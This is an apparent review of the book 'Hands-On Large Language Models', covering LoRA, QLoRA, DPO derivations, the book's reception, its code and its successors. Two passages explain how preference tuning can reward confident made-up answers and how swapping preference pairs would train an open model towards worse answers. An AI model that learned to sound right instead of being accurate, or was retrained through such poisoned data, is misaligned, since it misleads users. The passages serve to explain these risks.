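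Users can also continue pretraining a model on texts from their own field before fine-tuning it. The chapter does this with the film reviews, masking 15% of their tokens. The original model fills the gap in "What a horrible ___!" with abstract nouns, while the retrained model uses film-related words.

The last task, named-entity recognition, labels each token instead of the whole text. BERT's tokenizer splits "Maarten" into "Ma", "arte" and "n", so the code has to convert the word's label into three token labels, marking the first token as the beginning of a person's name and the others as its continuation. The fine-tuned model labels all three correctly, with scores above 0.99.

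Readers should be careful with the evaluation code for this task in *Hands-On Large Language Models*, because it passes each token to the scoring program as if it were a separate sentence. A model that finds "Dean" but misses "Palmer" therefore gets credit for half the name, whereas the usual measure gives credit only for whole names.

### Instruction tuning with LoRA and QLoRA

Chapter 12 divides chatbot training into pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Few readers can afford pretraining. Chapter 1 estimates that Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million GPU hours to train, which would cost about $5 million at $1.50 an hour. The book's example therefore starts from TinyLlama, a base model with 1.1 billion parameters.

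Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on examples of good answers to instructions. The book uses 3,000 conversations and adds markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. After this training, TinyLlama describes language models when asked about them.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and the software has to store several extra numbers for each one during training. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of that cost. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to add to it:

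y = Wx + (α / r) BAx

Here x is the layer's input and y is its output. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million numbers. At rank r = 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Multiplying a column of B by the matching row of A gives a 4,096 by 4,096 table, and the correction to W is the sum of eight such tables. This sum can't represent every possible change to W, so LoRA relies on the assumption that adapting a trained model takes only a fairly simple change. After training, the software can add the correction to W permanently, so the model runs as fast as before.

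The setting α controls the strength of the correction. *Hands-On Large Language Models* suggests, as a rule of thumb, setting α to twice the rank, but the code beside it uses a rank of 64 and an α of 32, which multiplies the correction by 0.5 instead of 2. Both can work with a suitable learning rate, but changing the rank alone also changes the strength of the correction.

QLoRA combines LoRA with quantization, which stores weights less precisely. At 32 bits (4 bytes) each, TinyLlama's 1.1 billion weights take up 4.4 gigabytes. QLoRA stores each weight in 4 bits, which can represent only 16 values, so the software splits the weights into small blocks, stores a scale for each block, and rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 levels on that scale. At 4 bits each, the weights would take up 0.55 gigabytes, but the total in practice is about 1 gigabyte according to the notes, probably because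 parts of the model stay at higher precision. The compressed weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only A and B, which are not quantized.

The chapter then covers how to evaluate a fine-tuned model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Neither perplexity nor the number of words an answer shares with a reference answer shows whether the answer is true. The chapter also describes benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. Alammar and Grootendorst warn that training towards one benchmark can damage other abilities, and they advise readers to test models for their intended use.

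### Reward models and DPO

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model good answers but doesn't tell it which of two acceptable answers people like better. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better. In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on these pairs. It is typically a copy of the language model whose last layer returns a single score instead of token probabilities. A common loss for it is

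−log σ(r_better − r_worse)

where r is the score and σ is the function that chapter 4's logistic regression uses to turn a total into a probability. Scores of 2 and 1 give a loss of 0.31. If the worse answer had the 2, the loss would be 1.31. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that training a reliable reward model is difficult and that a poor one can badly affect the language model trained on its scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method the book's code uses, needs no separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. RLHF seeks a high reward but penalises moving too far from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning. The best possible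 model under that rule gives answer y to prompt x the probability

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y) / β) / Z(x)

π_ref is the reference model's probability, β sets how strong the penalty is, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is hard to calculate, because it adds up over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting that difference into the reward model's loss, with the model in training (π) in place of the ideal one, gives the DPO loss:

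−log σ(β [log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))])

Here y_w is the better answer and y_l the worse. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training raises the log-probability of the better answer by 2 and lowers that of the worse by 3, the better answer becomes about 7 times as likely as before and the worse one about a twentieth as likely. With β = 0.1, the book's setting, the loss is then −log σ(0.1 × 5), or about 0.474. With β = 0.5 it would be 0.079, so moving further from the reference model could reduce it much less.

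*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that it performs similarly to or better than existing RLHF methods with almost no tuning of settings. The method was a sensible choice for a book with modest hardware requirements. The exercise trains the model for 200 steps of eight pairs each, so it uses at most 1,600 pairs.

### What the book means by "alignment"

O'Reilly's table of contents lists a section called "Preference-Tuning / Alignment / RLHF", a title that uses the three terms as near synonyms. In this sense, aligning a model means making it favour the kinds of answer that people (or another model acting as judge) have marked as better, for example because they are politer, more useful, or more cautious about dangerous requests. AI safety researchers usually use "alignment" more broadly, to mean that a system reliably does what its developers and users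 intend, including in situations unlike its training and when nobody is checking.

The DPO loss shows part of the difference between the two meanings. It depends only on the gap between the answers, so if the log-probability of the better answer falls by 1 and that of the worse answer falls by 6, the loss is again 0.474. The model's preference for the better answer has grown, even though the model is now less likely to generate that answer.

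The pairs also don't record why a rater preferred one answer. Suppose a user asks about an obscure law, and one answer confidently states a made-up rule while the other expresses uncertainty. A rater who doesn't check may prefer the made-up rule. Training on many such pairs would reward sounding right. When the raters' choices fit both sounding right and being accurate, a model that had learned to sound right could get the same loss as one that had learned to be accurate. The two models would behave differently on questions where a convincing answer is false.

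*Direct Preference Optimization* leaves open how well the learned preferences carry over to unfamiliar prompts, compared with those from an explicit reward model. It also asks whether a slight fall in performance in one experiment was over-optimization, in which a model keeps improving on the training measure while its answers get worse by the standard people care about. Answering either question requires tests on new kinds of prompts, with judges who check the facts, because a low loss on the book's pairs can't settle either one.

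### Responsible use and open models

The book's main passage on responsible use, in chapter 1, briefly covers five subjects. Models can reproduce and amplify biases in their training data, and because companies seldom share that data, users can discover the biases only by trying the model. People may not realise they are talking to a machine, and a medical application might count as a regulated medical device. Models can state falsehoods confidently and help people produce fake news. It is unclear who owns a model's output, especially if it resembles a passage from the training data. Finally, governments have begun to introduce regulation, such as the European AI Act.

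Alammar and Grootendorst urge readers to learn more about these subjects elsewhere, and the passage offers few procedures. The table of contents lists no section on catastrophic risk or interpretability research. The book aims to teach practice, so this is more a limit of scope than a fault, but readers who want to understand the debate about AI safety will need other books.

Alammar and Grootendorst prefer open models, whose weights anyone can download. In chapter 1, they say the freedom to experiment with a model, look inside it and run it locally "arguably provides more benefits" than proprietary models do. Running a model locally also lets users keep sensitive material, such as patient data, on their own machines. They acknowledge that proprietary models tend to perform better and don't require a powerful graphics card or much expertise.

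Alammar and Grootendorst overstate some of their case for open models. They say that users can't fine-tune a proprietary model themselves, but OpenAI had sold fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 through its API since 2023 without releasing the weights. They also credit open models with "complete transparency" about how they produce an output. But the weights are as hard to interpret as the embeddings in Part I, and Alammar and Grootendorst note in the same chapter that developers of open models seldom share the training data, so their questions about bias and copyright apply to most open models too. In one sentence, they also describe a "permissive" licence as one that forbids commercial use, but permissive licences normally allow it, as Phi-3-mini's MIT licence does.

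The passage on responsible use omits a risk that follows from the book's own methods. Someone with an open model can swap the better and worse answers in a preference dataset, and DPO will then train the model to prefer the worse ones. With LoRA, this takes as little compute as the original exercise, and the developer can't take the weights back once they are public.

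## The companion code, the book's reception and its successors

Alammar and Grootendorst published the code for the book's examples, including the fine-tuning exercises, in a free GitHub repository. It has twelve notebooks, one per chapter, which mix text with code the reader can run. The repository doesn't include the text of the book, though one commenter on Hacker News had expected a free e-book. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone reuse and change the code, even in commercial products, if they keep the licence and copyright notices.

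On the repository's front page, reproduced by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, the authors advise readers to use Google Colab, which runs notebooks on Google's computers through a web browser. They built and tested the examples mainly on Colab's free machine, which has a T4 graphics card (GPU) with 16 GB of memory. They also link to their illustrated guides to subjects the book covers briefly or not at all, such as quantization, reasoning models and image generation.

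### Models that fit a free machine

In chapter 1, which O'Reilly offers for free, Alammar and Grootendorst write that the book is "for the GPU-poor", meaning people without a powerful graphics card. Memory is their main obstacle, because a card generally can't run a model that doesn't fit in its memory. At 2 bytes per parameter, Phi-3-mini's 3.8 billion parameters take up 7.6 GB. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion, would take up 140 GB and need the memory of nine T4 cards.

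Alammar and Grootendorst say that Phi-3-mini runs on devices with less than 8 GB of graphics memory, but unless the user compresses the model, this is true only for short texts. The cached keys and values take up 32 blocks × 2 × 3,072 numbers × 2 bytes, or about 0.4 MB, per token. A full context of 4,096 tokens adds 1.6 GB, for a total of 9.2 GB. The free Colab machine has plenty of memory for this.

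Phi-3-mini was also good for its size. Microsoft reported in 2024 that it rivalled GPT-3.5 and scored 69% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, as quoted on Hugging Face's documentation page for the model, *Phi-3*. It can run without a graphics card, but slowly. In the authors' video course, Alammar runs it on an ordinary processor and warns that generating 50 tokens may take around two minutes. A graphics card takes a few seconds.

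A few examples, such as chapter 4's test of GPT-3.5, use a company's model over the internet instead. The reader needs an account with the company to run these, and the graphics card makes no difference.

### Does the code still run?

The book's first program asks Phi-3-mini for a joke about chickens. About eleven months after publication, a beginner ran it with version 4.56.1 of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, and got an error. After asking ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini for help without success, the beginner posted *Cannot solve 'DynamicCache'... 'seen_tokens' error!* on Hugging Face's forum.

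The cause was the setting `trust_remote_code=True`, which makes the library download and run the Python code stored with the model. This is useful when a model is too new for the library to support. The code stored with Phi-3-mini looks up the value `seen_tokens` in the cache of keys and values. Newer versions of the library no longer have that value, so the program stops.

Deleting the line fixes the problem because the library now has its own code for Phi-3. Another reader of the book reported the same error in *AttributeError*, a post on a programming question site, where the answer was to change `True` to `False`, which has the same effect. The forum reply also mentions installing an older version of the library (4.48.3 or earlier), but deleting the line is better because it avoids the security risk of running downloaded code.

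The code in O'Reilly's preview of chapter 3 has the same setting, so anyone typing in the printed examples will probably get the error more than once. The authors can correct the online notebooks, but they seldom update them now. beam's *Is HandsOnLLM/Hands-On-Large-Language-Models still actively maintained?* (2026), a page from a site that tracks software projects, dates the latest change to 24 April 2026 and classes the repository as "dying". That label is harsh, since the code for a finished book doesn't need new features. But the libraries it uses keep changing, so readers will probably have to make some repairs themselves.

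GitHub users have continued to "star" the repository, a kind of public bookmark, since work on it ended. It had 3,673 stars on 15 January 2025 and about 16,100 in September 2025, according to HandsOnLLM, the authors' GitHub page. The count reached about 23,200 on 10 March 2026 and 29,226 in October 2026. It grew by roughly 1,500 a month during most of 2025 and by 664 in the month before the October count. Stars don't measure how many people ran the notebooks.

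### Endorsements

The repository's front page includes praise from five people. Andrew Ng, the founder of the online school DeepLearning.AI, praises the book's "beautifully illustrated and insightful descriptions of complex topics". Josh Starmer, who makes the StatQuest videos on statistics, writes that he can't think of a more important book to read right now. Luis Serrano, who runs the teaching site Serrano Academy, promises that readers will go "from zero to expert" with the book.

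The other two created tools that the book teaches. Nils Reimers wrote sentence-transformers, the library behind chapter 10, and was a director at Cohere, where Alammar also worked. Leland McInnes wrote UMAP and HDBSCAN, which chapter 5 uses to group documents. Both know their tools well enough to notice mistakes in those chapters, but they also benefit when a popular book recommends their software. Ng's school hosts the authors' course, and Starmer later made one with them.

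Authors and publishers choose which endorsements to print, so these are weak evidence of quality, and some are exaggerated. McInnes says readers will end up "fine-tuning and building your own large language models with confidence". Readers do fine-tune generative models in chapter 12, but they start from one that somebody else pretrained.

### What readers liked and disliked

By March 2026 the book had 242 ratings on Goodreads, with an average of 4.3 stars. Of these, 109 were five-star, 97 were four-star and 36 were three-star, with none lower. Rating is voluntary, and readers who gave up early may well not have left one. The ratings also don't measure how much readers learned. Two reviewers say they never got to some or all of the code examples, which are central to a hands-on book.

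Many written reviews praise the book's drawings and level of detail. Regis Hattori places it between a blog post and an academic paper, which he considers ideal for developers and engineering managers. A reviewer who teaches professional courses at Eindhoven University of Technology lists it first among the standard books for the class because it explains the models visually without much linear algebra.

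Hattori also complains that some diagrams appear without explanation, and another reader found some of them misleading. This is a serious criticism of a book that puts drawings before equations, because a reader who doesn't understand a drawing often has no formula to consult instead. Chapter 3's drawing for the gardening email could mislead readers, since its percentages don't match the code's output.

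Alexandre Mare wanted more on how the Transformer works internally, and a bonus chapter on techniques such as grouped-query attention and mixture of experts (in which only part of a network processes each token). Chapter 3 briefly covers grouped-query attention, and the authors have since published a free guide to mixture of experts. Emre Sevinç liked the book but recommends *Natural Language Processing with Transformers*, also from O'Reilly, to readers who want a more technical account.

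The complaints about fine-tuning are harder to dismiss. One reviewer calls the last chapter "a little rushed", another struggled with it, and Hattori counts far fewer code examples there than elsewhere. O'Reilly's table of contents supports them, since embedding models and BERT classifiers get a chapter each, while chapter 12 alone covers instruction tuning, LoRA, quantization, evaluation, reward models and DPO. The advice on LoRA's α setting also contradicts the code beside it, so some of the confusion is the authors' fault. The publisher promises "a deeper understanding of how to train LLMs", so fine-tuning is well within the book's scope.

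The repository received 147 points on Hacker News, where commenters mainly argued about the use of Python. One thought a faster language such as C++ or Rust would suit the subject better, because readers who want to do something the libraries don't cover will soon need one. Others replied that the libraries already do the heavy calculations in those languages, and that lessons on memory management would be a distraction. The replies seem right for this book, since its exercises rely on existing libraries throughout.

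### Slips in chapter 1

The free first chapter has a few factual mistakes, none of which affects the explanations. For example, Alammar and Grootendorst write that OpenAI trained GPT-1 on 7,000 books and on Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, but OpenAI's 2018 paper describes only the books. OpenAI added Common Crawl to the training data with GPT-3.

They also put the cost of creating the Llama 2 models above $5,000,000, although the 3,311,616 GPU hours in their footnote come to $4,967,424 at their assumed price of $1.50 an hour. The difference is trivial, since a price of $1.51 would bring the total above $5 million. More importantly, they call this figure the "total costs" of creating the models, but it covers only the rental of GPUs for training and leaves out staff and data.

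Another error is in a list of applications, which refers readers to chapter 12 for creating or fine-tuning an embedding model, although that material is in chapter 10. Readers can report such mistakes on O'Reilly's errata page.

### Translations

The Chinese edition came out in May 2025 under a title that means "Illustrated Large Models". Its translator had first understood Transformers through Alammar's blog post "The Illustrated Transformer" and accepted the job on seeing his name. The translator describes chapter 3 as an expansion of that post. The translator also added an appendix of 200 interview questions about language models, and later thanked readers for more than 50 corrections. Some of those errors may have come from the English text and others from the translation.

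The book has two German versions. O'Reilly published *Große Sprachmodelle zum Anfassen* in March 2025, with a notice that AI had helped to translate it, and Rheinwerk published *Praxisbuch Large Language Models* in October 2025. At the start of chapter 5, O'Reilly's version translates "topic modeling" as "Themenmodellierung", while Rheinwerk's keeps the English term in the chapter title and puts "supervised" in brackets after its German equivalent. The difference matters to programmers because the English words appear again in the code.

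### What the authors did next

Alammar and Grootendorst's first follow-up was the short course *How Transformer LLMs Work* (2025) for DeepLearning.AI, which covers the part of the book that Mare found too thin. They then wrote a book for Chinese readers about the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, especially DeepSeek-R1. On the *Books* page of his website, Grootendorst says that the DeepSeek book has almost 120 colour illustrations and covers mixture of experts, reasoning models and attention. He also says that the 2024 book became one of O'Reilly's best-sellers.

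In June 2026 Grootendorst appeared on Ben Lorica's O'Reilly podcast, *Generative AI in the Real World*. By then he had left healthcare for Google DeepMind, where he works on Gemma, a family of small open models, and explains it to developers. He has been enthusiastic about models that run on a phone since the 2024 book, but promoting them now also helps his employer, and he jokes about selling Gemma too hard. When Lorica asked what a developer with little time most needs to know, Grootendorst chose chapters 2 and 3, on tokens, embeddings and attention. He argued that developers get a feel for what is going wrong much more easily if they know how the models work.

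*An Illustrated Guide to AI Agents* followed in September 2026. It has 450 pages, and O'Reilly rates it "intermediate to advanced", a level above the earlier book. An early chapter list, which O'Reilly marked as not final, shows which topics the authors thought needed more coverage.

| Subject | 2024 book | Agents book (early list) |
|---|---|---|
| How language models work | Chapters 1–3 | Chapter 2 |
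| Reasoning | Part of chapter 6 | Chapter 3 |
| Memory | Part of chapter 7 | Chapter 4 |
| Tools | Part of chapter 7 | Chapter 5 |
| Planning and reflection | No section | Chapter 6 |
| Evaluation | Part of chapter 12 | Chapter 7, on agents |
| Several agents working together | No section | Chapter 8 |
| Images and other media | Chapter 9, on understanding images | Chapters 9 and 10, on understanding and generation |
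| Coding agents | No section | Chapter 11 |
| Training | Chapters 10–12 | Chapter 12, on agents |
| Small models | Used throughout | Chapter 13, "Tiny Agents" |

Much of this material expands on sections of chapters 6 and 7 of the 2024 book. The new book has no chapters devoted to classification, topic modeling or search, which take up three chapters of the older one. The two therefore overlap less than their shared style suggests, and someone who wants to sort 40,000 documents by subject still needs the 2024 book.

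The authors' idea of an agent has changed less than the number of chapters suggests. On the podcast, Grootendorst called an agent an "LLM in a for loop" with tools, memory and perhaps some guardrails, which is close to the ReAct loop in chapter 7. The new book's definition starts with a reasoning model, which has learned to work through a problem before it answers, and adds planning. Grootendorst distinguishes an agent from an ordinary program by who decides the order of the steps. A program might always carry out steps 1, 2 and 3, whereas an agent could choose 3, 3, 1, 2, 1 and 3.

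Memory has changed most. In chapter 7, it means sending a chatbot the earlier conversation or a summary of it. Grootendorst's example for agents is translating a large program from Python into C++ or Rust, which can take hundreds of steps. The agent has to keep track of which files it has changed, in what order, and what state the program is in. If a summary omits one of those details, the agent could redo finished work or build on a file it never translated.
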